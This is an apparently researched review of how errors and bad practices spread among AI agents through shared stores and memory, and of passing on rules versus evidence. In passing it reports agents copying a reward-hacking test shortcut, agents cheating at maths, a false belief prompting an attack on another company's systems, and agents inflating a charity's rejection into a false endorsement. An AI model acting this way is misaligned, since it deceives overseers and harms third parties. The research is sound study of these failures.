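The number of agents that a wrong rule affects depends on how many new agents read it, what share of them follow it, and how long it stays in the shared store before someone checks it. If 200 new agents start work every hour, 30% of them follow the rule, and the first audit comes after 24 hours, the rule affects

200 × 0.30 × 24 = 1,440 agents.

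Suppose the rule is "abort the run if the gradient spikes" and each agent trains 20 small models at the low learning rate. Each agent that follows the rule loses three good runs on average, so together they lose more than 4,000 good runs in a day. An audit after six hours would limit the damage to 360 agents.

The 30% is the hardest of these numbers to know. It may also rise over time, because agents that follow a rule leave behind work that others can copy.

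### Copying on a public wiki

The best record of agents copying one another comes from an accident. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, thousands of AI agents wrote on a few small German wikis that nobody had set up for them. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, OpenAI was testing the agents and confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

Each agent had to answer five or six timed questions in a row, each requiring a number from a public statistics website. Many agents got the same questions at about the same time. An agent that had reached the fourth question would write down what it had encountered so that an agent still on the second could prepare. No agent remembered anything after its test, so one group could pass information to the next only through the wiki's pages.

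Four researchers later recovered every edit with the help of the wiki's operator and published the record. It preserves what each agent wrote and also what the agent could have seen just before writing. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used it to study 1,201 usernames that had written on at least one page about a test task. (An agent could change its name, so this is only roughly the number of agents.)

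The wiki had no index, so agents found pages mainly through the feed, a list of the latest edits. When a page took up a fifth of the feed's last 100 lines, newcomers chose to write on it about a fifth of the time. Visibility affected their choice much more than popularity did. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, newcomers were eight times as likely to choose a page with ten lines in the feed as a page with one. Among equally visible pages, the chance roughly doubled once a page had a few authors, but it was no higher with fifty.

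Agents chose their names in much the same way, building them from pieces such as "Scout" and "Helper". Only 6% of the pieces had never appeared in an earlier name. If 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers also used it.

To study wording, De Marzo and colleagues followed 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. They compared the form an agent used first with that form's share of earlier uses on the page. A slope of 1 would mean agents used each form in proportion to its share.

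| Kind of choice | Example | Slope | Combined habit (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Typing habits | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |

The last column comes from their formula for the chance that an agent writes form A:

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ.

Here ρ is A's share of the earlier uses on the page, μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the chance that it writes B when the page contains only A. The sum m = μ_A + μ_B measures how much agents fall back on their own habits.

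The formula also indicates roughly how long an arbitrary first choice lasts. Suppose agents have no preference between the two forms (μ_A = μ_B), and the first agent on a page happens to write A. On average, the nth use then multiplies the gap between A's share and one half by 1 − m/n. After 100 uses, A's average share is still about 84% if m is 0.09, as for the coined names, and 65% if m is 0.28. A first choice therefore lasts longest where the model has no habit of its own, which is likely to be the case for a newly invented rule.

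The page in front of an agent had the strongest influence. In 348 cases where the page favoured one form and recent use across the wiki favoured the other, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Human groups usually include people who remember what came before a convention, but the typical agent on the wiki was active for about two hours, and none had been there long enough to remember an alternative.

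The record doesn't prove that each agent copied the text available to it, because the logs don't show which text it read. Agents using the same page also tended to have the same task, and may have had the same model and instructions, so they could have chosen the same words independently. That is less likely for the names coined on the wiki, which matched most closely.

### Did wrong answers spread too?

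De Marzo and colleagues measured where and how agents wrote, not whether wrong answers spread. They suggest, but did not test, that claims about the right answer would be easy to plant in the same way. Wrong answers may be harder to plant, because an agent can look up a statistic and find that a note is wrong, whereas it has no reason to prefer "R4" to "#4". But an agent that reads other agents' answers to save time may not check.

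Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the same data and counted 4,320 edits, almost a third of the total, in which agents passed information to one another. This count measures how much the agents communicated, not whether they were right. Murtuza's first analysis seemed to find strong evidence that different agents were coordinating their edits, but it tested whether pairs of edits came from different agents after selecting only pairs that did. In the corrected analysis, edits made close together on a page tended to come from the same agent.

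A false belief did spread among another group of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to an independent investigation summarised in *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026). A few agents read a paper about the benchmark they were working on and wrongly concluded that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. The belief spread through a message board and helped to motivate a large attack on another company's systems.

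None of those agents could see how the scoring worked. The first few made a plausible guess from partial evidence, and the others received that guess in a form they couldn't test. This is the closest real case to a wrong rule spreading through a shared store, although the agents worked at the same time rather than reading notes left by earlier ones.

Pavlova and Tanaka built a small game to study how such beliefs take hold. Each agent sees only a fragment of a hidden national flag, guesses the country and exchanges guesses with the others. A white and red fragment, for example, could belong to France or Peru. When GPT-4o agents talked in pairs, accuracy was highest in groups of 16. Larger groups were less likely to agree almost unanimously on the wrong country, but more likely to split between the right country and another plausible one. In one example, a group of 16 correctly settled on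 France, while a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

The effect of listening to others depended on how the agents communicated. When every agent could see all the current guesses, telling agents to take those guesses more seriously raised the share of correct final answers from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, relying too much on others made the group less accurate because it could amplify a wrong report.

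### One bad practice in a network of 256 agents

Experiments can establish causes that the wiki record can't. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and told them not to use a shortcut that would pass it. Using the shortcut is deliberate rule-breaking, so an honest mistake might spread at a different rate. But the agents shared their work in much the same way as agents that use a shared store.

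In the largest experiment, Vaid connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent used the shortcut in every round. Among the agents that were free to choose, the share using it rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents used it 44% of the time if at least one neighbour had, and 2% if none had. But on a second problem, none of the agents used the shortcut, so the spread evidently depends a lot on the task.

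Agents also copied the shortcut less often when the record showed that earlier uses had been rejected. In smaller teams, nearly every agent copied it when the record showed that the system had accepted it. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every use, 34% of the agents that saw the rejected code still used the shortcut. Marking a bad example as bad therefore only partly prevents copying, because the example still shows how to do it. Explicit warnings from other agents worked better in the large networks, where they kept the share using the shortcut at 12% instead of 30%.

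The results also varied widely by model. One accepted example raised use of the shortcut from 44% to 96% with one model and from 17% to 58% with another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the shortcut and reported the faulty test every time.

Agents picked up shortcuts much less from written notes than from examples. When an agent that had seen an accepted shortcut went on to a new problem in the same conversation, it used a shortcut again 70% of the time, against 32% for agents without that experience. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents respond more to stored trajectories than to stored rules. It also suggests that the 30% in the exposure sum could be far too high for a bare rule and far too low for a rule with a working example.

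Bad practices can also spread suddenly without a planted agent. Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating quickly spread. Other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools to do so.

### How a rejection became an endorsement

In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, a long-running project that has grown from four agents to 27. The agents work on shared goals for eight hours a day and communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. Kozobarich observed them at work without a comparison group and chose the most telling episodes to describe.

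Each agent takes up to 40 actions and then decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues with the shorter version. Within a session, an agent that notices something odd can check its log of actions. After several summaries, the file may contain only a conclusion, such as "I checked the document thoroughly", with no record of what the agent checked or what it still doubted.

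In one project, the agents built a tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and saved a note in memory to mention it in all future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

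The false claim clearly passed through memory, but it isn't clear how much it grew there. The agents were writing sales messages, which gave them a reason to exaggerate each time. A sequence of saved memory files would help separate what the agents invented in the messages from what they distorted in the summaries.

Corrections didn't always work either. When a technical fault led the agents to vote one agent out of a game, a human administrator explained that the fault was real. Another agent still recorded that the excluded agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues." An agent that later read this note would inherit an accusation the administrator had already refuted.

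The group could also lose a true belief. In the same game, an agent announced in the public chat that it was a saboteur and then denied it. Another agent showed the timestamped message, but the denial was so confident that others began to doubt the log, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. The agents can search the Village's full history, but Kozobarich found that they seldom use what they have recorded.

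### A model of errors passing between agents

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of an error much as epidemiologists model the spread of disease. (This is not the Xie who wrote *Forage V2*.) The model represents a team of agents as a network, with an arrow from agent j to agent i if i reads what j writes. It tracks one false claim, and an agent has adopted the claim if it states the claim or relies on it.

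Let s_i(t) be the chance that agent i holds the false claim in round t, β the chance that reading it from one colleague is enough to make an agent adopt it, and δ the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. Then

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + [1 − s_i(t)] × [1 − ∏(1 − βs_j(t))].

The product ∏ covers every agent j whose messages i reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim but adopted it from at least one colleague. If β is 30%, an agent adopts the claim 30% of the time after reading it from one colleague and 66% of the time after reading it from three. The model treats the three messages as independent, even if two of the colleagues copied from the third. An agent that did the same would be mistaking repeated claims for additional evidence, much as happens in an information cascade.

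When few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

βρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly its connections feed an error back into the group. In a team of n agents that all read one another, it equals n − 1. With five agents and a β of 10%, the error grows unless an agent that holds it has at least a 40% chance of dropping it in each round. With nine agents, the figure is 80%.

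This condition suits agents that talk back and forth, but not agents that inherit from predecessors. In a strict one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, yet an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. For inheritance, a better guide is how many later agents read each affected agent's notes. If R agents read them and each adopts the error with probability β, the number of affected agents is multiplied by βR in each generation. With β at 30%, the error dies out if three agents read each affected agent's notes (βR = 0.9) and keeps spreading if four do (βR = 1.2).

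Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in teams that included a reviewer. Putting the notice in the instructions made the error more likely to spread, since agents normally obey their instructions, but it still had to reach the other agents through ordinary messages.

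How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks, a central agent passes work to the others and collects the results. Errors that started with the central agent reached the whole team in both frameworks, but those that started with another agent reached only about 10% of the team in one and 16% in the other. A shared store is similarly central because every agent reads from it.

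Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work builds on them. On average, 1.0 rounds of work were contaminated before a correction in the second round, 2.9 before one in the fourth and 3.9 before one in the sixth. But they counted the contamination before the correction, which is almost bound to increase with delay. The result shows that a late correction leaves more to clean up, but it doesn't show that agents resist being corrected late.

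### Tracing each claim to its source

To limit the spread, Xie and colleagues added a program that reads every message before other agents see it. The program splits the message into single claims and records where each one came from and which other claims support or contradict it. It lets a claim through if it follows from claims already confirmed, and sends the message back for correction if a claim contradicts them. It treats any other claim as uncertain and, depending on the setting, either labels it as unverified and passes it on or looks for outside evidence first.

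The researchers then planted errors that they had made to look credible. As a comparison, they had agents review their own messages before sending them. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.)

| Protection | Tasks kept free of the planted error | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 101 seconds | 13,212 |
| Family tree, uncertain claims labelled | 89% | 150 seconds | 20,789 |
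| Family tree, uncertain claims from influential agents checked | 93% | 179 seconds | 30,947 |
| Family tree, all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 215 seconds | 56,314 |

Most of the benefit came with the first version of the program. Checking every uncertain claim used almost three times as many tokens as labelling them and gave an improvement of five percentage points.

The program had to block bad claims as well as detect them. When the researchers turned off blocking but left the checks running, only 3% of tasks stayed free of the error, about the same as with no protection (2%). The share was 14% without the checks and 40% when the program judged whole messages instead of single claims.

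For the final checks, Xie and colleagues compared claims with a knowledge base they had built, but nobody has such a reference for a newly discovered rule. The program would probably treat the gradient rule as uncertain at first. The family tree could usefully show that the rule came from one agent's 40 runs, but checking whether it is right would still take new runs. If the program confirmed the rule by mistake, it would then block any true claim that contradicted it.

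### What research agents pass on to newcomers

Some systems are designed for agents to continue one another's work. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents work for nearly 12 days on setting the weights of a small language model without training it. The agents had no manager or assigned tasks. At the start of each session, an agent read a summary of the best results, untested ideas, unchecked results and neglected lines of work in the shared record. It then picked an earlier contribution, copied its exact code, made one change and published the outcome.

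The agents published 1,703 contributions and cut the error score from 3.39 to 1.899. Good results spread quickly. Of the 232 contributions that set a new record, other agents built on 194 within six hours.

Agents also posted 165 checks of 95 earlier contributions, each check by a different account from the original, and none reported a failure. If the 95 were a random sample and agents had reported every failure, probably no more than about 3% of contributions would be wrong. But agents chose what to check, and any failed checks they didn't post left no record. Other accounts had reproduced only 40 of the 144 earlier contributions behind the winning method.

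Rerunning code can confirm a score without confirming that the change was an improvement. The agents scored all their attempts on the same 200 texts and kept whatever lowered the error, and the last record beat the previous one by 0.0000003. With more than 1,100 scored attempts, some of the small gains may be due to luck with those texts, and a rerun on the same texts would reproduce those gains too.

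Explanations got less scrutiny than scores. When progress stalled near 1.90, agents wrote that their method was stuck at a point from which small changes could not improve it, and they blamed unused parts of the model. Nobody tested these explanations separately. By then, more than a third of all activity was going into a single group of similar ideas. The researchers changed the summary to highlight neglected work and told eight of the agents to look at it first. Within hours, one of them used a neglected part of the model to set a new record, though only by a small margin. Because the summary and the instructions changed together, it is unclear which change helped.

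In one case, an agent posted an untested idea with a placeholder score of −1. Because lower scores were better, the summary ranked the idea first, and the researchers had to remove the score by hand.

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which one lasting agent directs a series of short-lived workers. It gives each worker an earlier program to improve, along with instructions and relevant past findings. The lasting agent can also rewrite its own methods, including how it chooses programs and what it tells the workers, but it can't change the official scoring.

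On one task, a worker reported that the shared notes credited the leading program with improvements it did not contain, so the lasting agent gave workers a list of measured gains instead. On another task, the lasting agent had written a selection rule backwards, so the system kept the five weakest programs and discarded better ones. After the agent found the mistake, it restored a discarded program, and the eventual winner descended from that program.

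The agent also found a fault in one of its own tests. After correcting the test, it discovered that some earlier work had made the program worse, and it changed its advice to the workers. It withdrew at least one of its own changes on 12 of the 21 tasks. Ahmed and colleagues analysed only one run of each task, so they can't say how much any correction improved the result. The agent could catch these mistakes because it had kept the discarded programs and the history of each change, which let it compare a rule's intended effect with its actual effect.

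## Should agents pass on conclusions or the records behind them?

The agent that studied gradient spikes could have left its successors a seven-word rule or the logs of its 40 training runs. The rule is short, and the next agent could follow it directly. The logs are much longer and the next agent would have to interpret them, but they include the learning rates, which a reader would need to find the mistake. Researchers disagree about which an agent should pass on, and experiments from 2026 support both answers.

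### The case for conclusions

Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had an agent write a rule after every task. They used Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a mobile device with 12 apps and 101 tools. Gaia2 has separate "universes" with the same apps but different contacts, files and calendars. The agent collected rules from 244 tasks in eight universes, then attempted 76 tasks in two others, where names and dates from the first eight were useless.

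Each rule contained a short analysis of what went right or wrong, a trigger and an action. One agent had tried to reschedule a calendar event by creating a new one, but forgot to delete the original. The resulting rule was to create the new event, delete the old one and then check the calendar. A later agent had to replace some wine tastings with events of a different name. This was not quite rescheduling, but the agent recognized the similarity and followed the procedure each time.

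The agent ran on GPT-5-mini. For each new task, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, picked the 20 most relevant rules and added them to the agent's context.

| What the agent received | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 48.3% |
| Raw trajectories | 46.4% |
| 20 rules chosen by text similarity | 53.3% |
| Rules chosen at random (best number tested) | 53.8% |
| 20 rules chosen by GPT-5.2 | 56.1% |

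The best rules helped the agent complete about six more of the 76 tasks, averaged over three runs. Rules also worked better than trajectories at every number of past attempts that Allard and colleagues tested. With 40 attempts in the context, the gap on search tasks was 23.8 percentage points, partly because that many trajectories make the context so long that the model starts to handle it poorly.

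An agent can also have too many rules. When the researchers added rules at random, success peaked at 40 to 60 rules and then fell. Even the 20 well-chosen rules raised the total cost of a test run by 40%, from $15.27 to $21.40. Those rules averaged roughly 1,000 tokens each, so they were much more detailed than a conclusion like "abort the run if the gradient spikes".

On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service, the same method added only 1.3 points overall and slightly lowered success in phone support. Allard and colleagues suggest that phone support is harder to capture in a rule because the customer also acts on the device, in a different way each time.

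Results on coding tasks give some further support for passing on conclusions. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested an agent on six coding benchmarks, each time giving it memories from the other five. The average score was 52.3% without memory, 53.4% with trajectories (records of earlier tasks) and 56.0% with general insights. On Terminal-Bench 2, trajectories lowered the score from 31.5% to 27.0%, while insights raised it to 36.0%. The memories mostly transferred working habits, such as inspecting a program's interfaces before changing it and testing the result afterwards. Trajectories also contain these habits, but mixed with commands that belong to another task.

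### The case for records

The strongest evidence against passing on conclusions comes from systems that keep revising them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026; not the group behind *Agora*) gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to a set of puzzles and had it repeatedly condense them into rules. On 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory, its average success rate fell from 58.5% to 38.5% after ten rounds of condensing. It now failed 13 of them on all ten attempts. Because the solutions were all correct, the condensing must have caused the damage.

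The researchers then changed the information and actions available to the model when it updated its memory, while keeping the solutions and their order the same.

| How the model updates its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing rules | 43.2% |
| Adds new rules with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes rules but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Adds new rules without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
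| Keeps the solutions and writes no rules | 76.6% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the model could see its old rules, so the 20-point gap between them suggests that old rules make new ones worse. The audit of descendants by Wang and colleagues could not establish this. The comparison doesn't show the indirect route, in which an old rule first shapes a trajectory.

On shopping tasks, agents succeeded 64% of the time with rules drawn from eight past examples, but only 20% of the time with rules drawn from 128, the same as with no memory. Agents given the raw trajectories showed no such decline. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to rules losing the conditions under which they apply.

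Agents also seem to make better use of records than of conclusions. Zhao and colleagues found that agents relied more on trajectories than on rules at all six sizes of the Qwen3 model. The larger models wrote their own rules, which should have been better, but the content of those rules still had little effect on what the models did.

Records are particularly valuable to an agent that has to diagnose a failure. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, had a coding agent repeatedly improve the program that supplies a language model with its instructions and memory. When the agent saw only the code and scores of earlier attempts, the programs it wrote had a median accuracy of 34.6% on text classification. Adding written summaries, which evidently left out most of what the agent needed, raised this only to 34.9%. Giving the agent the full records raised it to 50.0%.

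The full records could run to 10 million tokens for one test of one program, far more than fits in a context window. The agent kept them in files and searched them as needed, opening a median of 82 files per round in the most demanding setting. This weakens the argument that records take up too much space, because storage is cheap and records fill the context window only if the system pastes them in whole.

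Better evidence still doesn't guarantee a better rule. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026), an agent's success was 3.75 points higher with rules that a model wrote from step-by-step records than with rules it wrote from summaries. But it was another 1.88 points higher with a fixed set of instructions that involved no learning. Zhang and colleagues also accept that agents can't accumulate raw histories indefinitely, because the histories grow without limit and are hard to combine.

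### Writing a rule for one task and then deleting it

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records and treating every rule as temporary. Their method, Anti-Persistence, stores only trajectories and outcomes. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves similar trajectories and may have a model write guidance for that task alone. After the agent attempts the task, the system stores the new trajectory and deletes the guidance.

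The system can use the old trajectories in four ways, which Wang and colleagues call modes.

| Mode | Trajectories retrieved | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to five, successful or not | The trajectories themselves |
| Imitation | Up to five successes | Actions to repeat, and when they apply |
| Strategic | Up to five successes | A plan with intermediate goals |
| Corrective | Up to five failures and one success | Mistakes to avoid, and why |

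To choose a mode, the system looks up as many as ten similar past tasks in a log of outcomes. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 if writing the guidance took an extra call to the model. The system averages the rewards for each mode, giving more weight to similar and recent tasks, and then calculates

score = average reward + 0.5√(ln N / n).

Here N is the number of similar tasks the system found, and n is the number of those that used the mode. The system picks the mode with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for modes with few recent trials, which helps prevent the hot stove effect, since a mode that failed early still gets another chance. The system also cycles through all the modes in the first three rounds and picks one at random 10% of the time after that.

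Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented household task, heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. The memory contains three failures. One agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, another put a potato on the table before heating it, and a third searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. Corrective mode scores highest, with an average reward of 0.65 and a bonus of 0.54 for a total of 1.19, ahead of strategic mode at 0.84. (The example deducts 0.20 for the extra call instead of 0.05.) A model therefore turns the three failures into three warnings, which disappear after the agent heats the egg and delivers it in six steps.

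The researchers compared four kinds of memory in nine settings, pairing each of three underlying models with household tasks, online shopping and simulated science. After ten rounds of learning, they tested each agent on held-out tasks.

| What the system keeps | Average success over nine settings |
|---|---|
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
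| Trajectories and rules | 49.3% |

Anti-Persistence beat stored trajectories in all nine settings, by 1 to 13 points. Storing the guidance for later tasks instead of deleting it lowered success in all four settings tested, by 28.0 and 12.3 points with Llama-4-Scout and by 3.3 and 6.7 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

These results are often closer to Allard and colleagues' position than they look. Anti-Persistence chose one of the three rule-writing modes for roughly three-quarters of tasks, and it did better than passing on the unprocessed trajectories. Both groups therefore found that an agent benefits when a model processes past records for it, but they differ on when the model should do this. If the model waits for the new task, it can use that task to select the relevant details instead of having to predict what unknown readers will need.

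Waiting has a price, although Wang and colleagues report the lowest average number of model calls for their method. The difference is small, at about 9.3 calls per task compared with 9.5 for stored trajectories, and a call that reads five long trajectories costs more than one that reads five short rules. The system also has to work out even a thoroughly reliable rule again every time, and each attempt is another opportunity to get it wrong. (Stored rules didn't help this system, however. On shopping tasks, adding a fixed set that GPT-5.5 had approved cut its success from 56% to 44%.)

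Deleting the guidance leaves the actions it led to in the stored trajectories, so agents can keep repeating past errors even though the store never holds a rule.

### Why the experiments disagree

The simplest explanation is that a trajectory helps most when the new task closely resembles the old one. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemTransfer*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to find items in a warehouse. They used the same model throughout and changed only its memory and its starting point. (This is not the group that studied lessons with missing conditions.)

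| What the robot had from earlier trips | Success from the original start | Success from a new start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| A written summary | 43.0% | 44.3% |
| The whole trajectory | 95.3% | 46.7% |
| The stretch that best matched its current view | 100.0% | 51.7% |

From the original start, the robot could repeat the recorded route. From a new start, trajectories lost about half their value and summaries lost none, but trajectories still did slightly better. Summaries held up less well when the researchers blocked a passage. With four recorded trips per task, the blockage cut the success rate from 44.0% to 17.3% with summaries, and from 66.0% to 37.0% with the best-matching stretches. All the recorded trips were close to perfect, so the experiment didn't test records that contain mistakes.

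How much the tasks differ from one another probably explains much of the conflict between the other studies too. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the same model that Allard and colleagues used, on household tasks. It succeeded on 52% of them without memory, 81% with all the trajectories and 48–60% with four kinds of stored rules. Allard and colleagues found that it did better with rules, so the choice of model alone can't explain the conflict. Household tasks come in a few types, so the record of heating an apple is almost a complete recipe for heating an egg. On Gaia2, however, every name, date and file in a trajectory comes from a different universe than the new task.

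Whether summaries or full records work better depends on the kind of task as well as its distance. In *S3Gym* (2026), which tested whether models improve at games by reviewing their own play, summaries worked best when experience could be reduced to a stable rule, and less well when a player had to reconstruct the exact position. At chess, three of seven models did better with summaries, three with the full history, and one equally well with both.

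Repeated updating is another likely cause, and it has the most direct support. In Allard and colleagues' main experiment, the agent wrote each rule once, after an attempt made without any rules. When they let it use its accumulated rules while it was still learning, it did better on the tasks it was learning from, but its success on new tasks fell from 56.1% to 50.7%. They suggest that an agent with guidance makes fewer and narrower mistakes, so its later rules don't cover the basic errors that come up in new tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that rules written in batches did 17 to 38 points worse on household tasks than rules written from the whole pool at once. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the agents that stored rules went through ten rounds of updating.

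Feedback doesn't explain this conflict, because the agents in both Allard and colleagues' main experiment and Wang and colleagues' experiment learned the true outcomes. Feedback does affect how good the rules are. When Allard and colleagues' agent wasn't told whether it had succeeded, it judged its own attempts correctly only 70% of the time, and its success on new tasks dropped to 51.2%. Neither group tested the other's method, so Allard and colleagues' long, specific rules might also do well over ten rounds if no model rewrote them.

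### Conclusions that travel with their evidence

An agent can also pass on both. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that writes a report on each failed or successful task and supplies the original records with it, so that a later agent can check the report's claims. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), every stored tip links to the trajectory it came from.

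Such links allow an agent to correct itself. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a game-playing agent whose guide gave a "brute" as the cause of its death. The agent later checked the recorded episode and found that the death message named only a Piglin. It added this to the guide and marked the earlier identification as unconfirmed. It could not have checked the identification using the guide alone.

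The most detailed version is in *AREAL-RSI* by Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that surveyed agent skills. It describes a leader agent and a team of research agents that all work on the same problem, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. The leader decides which findings to pass between the researchers. Each finding consists of the result, the proposed interpretation, the conditions tested, the remaining uncertainty and references to the supporting records.

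A finding also has a label. "Positive" means the sender considers it supported and usable, while "problem" means an unresolved failure or risk. The leader may send a problem to at most one agent besides the one that found it, because otherwise the whole team might pursue the same doubtful diagnosis. It can send a positive finding to any agent that might need it. To change a label from problem to positive, the leader must add at least one new reference, but the system checks only that the reference exists and comes from the right source, not that it proves the claim.

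The limit applies only to what the leader sends, and other agents can still find the problem in the public records. The instructions tell recipients to compare a finding with their own conditions and test it locally before adopting it, but the system doesn't enforce this, just as nothing made agents question the advisory notes in *Forage V2*.

Zhou and colleagues compared teams of four agents working on programs for graphics chips. In five of seven cases, agents that shared findings produced faster programs than agents that worked separately, but in the other two their programs were 13% and 31% slower. Teams that shared findings and also gave each agent a specialised role did best in all seven. The researchers did not repeat the runs or compare findings in the five-part format with bare conclusions, so the benefit of the format itself is untested.

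### The gradient rule with its evidence attached

In the five-part form, the finding from the 40 hypothetical training runs might read as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Result | 13 of 20 runs with an early gradient spike failed, compared with 7 of 20 runs without one. |
| Interpretation | An early spike may be a sign that the run will fail. |
| Tested conditions | Small models, with 20 runs at a high learning rate and 20 at a low one. Of the 20 runs with a spike, 16 used the high rate. |
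| Uncertainty | No comparison yet of runs with and without a spike at the same learning rate. No test of whether aborting helps. |
| References | Logs and settings for all 40 runs. |

This is still much shorter than one of Allard and colleagues' rules. An agent that trains at the low learning rate can now see that only four of the 20 spikes happened under its own conditions. If it opens the logs and sorts the runs by learning rate, it finds the same 25% failure rate with and without a spike, so the records give it no reason to abort.

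They don't prove that spikes are harmless at the low rate either. Even if the true failure rate for such runs were 65%, an agent that saw only four of them would see at most one failure about 13% of the time. The agent should let the next few spiking runs finish and add the results to the record.

The attached logs also make the rule much faster to check, because sorting 40 existing runs takes seconds, while testing the rule without them would mean training new models.

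The logs would help even if the first agent had never suspected the learning rate and had left it out of the tested conditions, because the settings would still be in the references. If nobody had recorded the learning rate, it would be missing from the new format just as it was from the old rule.

The limit on unresolved problems probably wouldn't have stopped this finding. A failure rate of 65% against 35% looks like decent support, so the first agent could reasonably have labeled it positive, and the leader could then have sent it to the whole team. A recipient that read only the first two lines would still abort its runs.

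## How can a rule be tested before others inherit it?

Evidence attached to a rule helps only the agents that examine it, and many will act on the stated rule alone. The alternative is to test each rule once, before any other agent can see it. An admission gate does this by keeping a new rule out of the shared store until it passes a set of checks. These range from a format check that takes milliseconds to a controlled experiment that may take days of computing, and the gradient rule would pass the faster ones.

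### Checks without trial runs

A format check confirms that a skill has the required parts, such as a name, a trigger and a body, but it doesn't test whether the advice is good. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, audited the files of SkillsBench, the benchmark on which human-curated skills had raised agents' scores. Four tasks came with leftover folders named after jobs, such as "senior-data-engineer", and nine files in them still contained placeholders like "TODO: Implement actual functionality". These files had passed the benchmark's automatic checks. They seem to have done no harm, probably because agents load a file's text only when they open it.

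A language model can review the content too. It may catch an invented command or a contradiction with an existing rule, but its review adds no evidence about whether the advice works. "Abort the run if the gradient spikes" sounds sensible, so a model would probably approve it.

Wang and colleagues tried this kind of review on online shopping tasks. GPT-5.5 assessed each new skill before it entered the store, and the success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But these were the same skills that cut the success rate of Anti-Persistence, which normally stores no rules, from 56.0% to 44.0%. The filter produced a better set of rules, but the second system did better with none. A reviewer that judges each rule on its own merits can't foresee this, because the effect depends on what the recipient already has. (Neither result comes with an uncertainty estimate,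 so part of each change may be luck.)

### Running tasks with and without the rule

A rule can be tested by comparing how agents perform with and without it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 98 public programming skills. For each skill, a model wrote ten requirements for a real software project that should call for that skill, along with automatic tests. Agents then attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without it, under four combinations of model and agent program.

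Han and colleagues tested each skill using the ten differences between the paired scores. If the skill has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of those patterns in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average. They called a skill helpful or harmful if the p-value was below 5%.

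Of the 98 skills, four helped, two hurt, and 92 had no significant effect. The average share of tests passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. The six significant results are about as many as chance would produce, since at a 5% threshold about five of 98 skills with no real effect should appear significant.

The most helpful skill probably does work, though. It raised the share of tests passed by 17.7 points, with gains in all four combinations. The transcripts show how it helped, since half the runs without it never added the software library needed to meet the requirements. The more harmful of the two bad skills lowered that share by 17.0 points because agents followed its templates even where they conflicted with the task's instructions.

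Han and colleagues also found that 40 of the 98 skills helped in one agent program and hurt in another running the same model. They conclude that a skill's value depends on where an agent uses it. That may be true, but noise alone would produce this kind of reversal in about half the skills.

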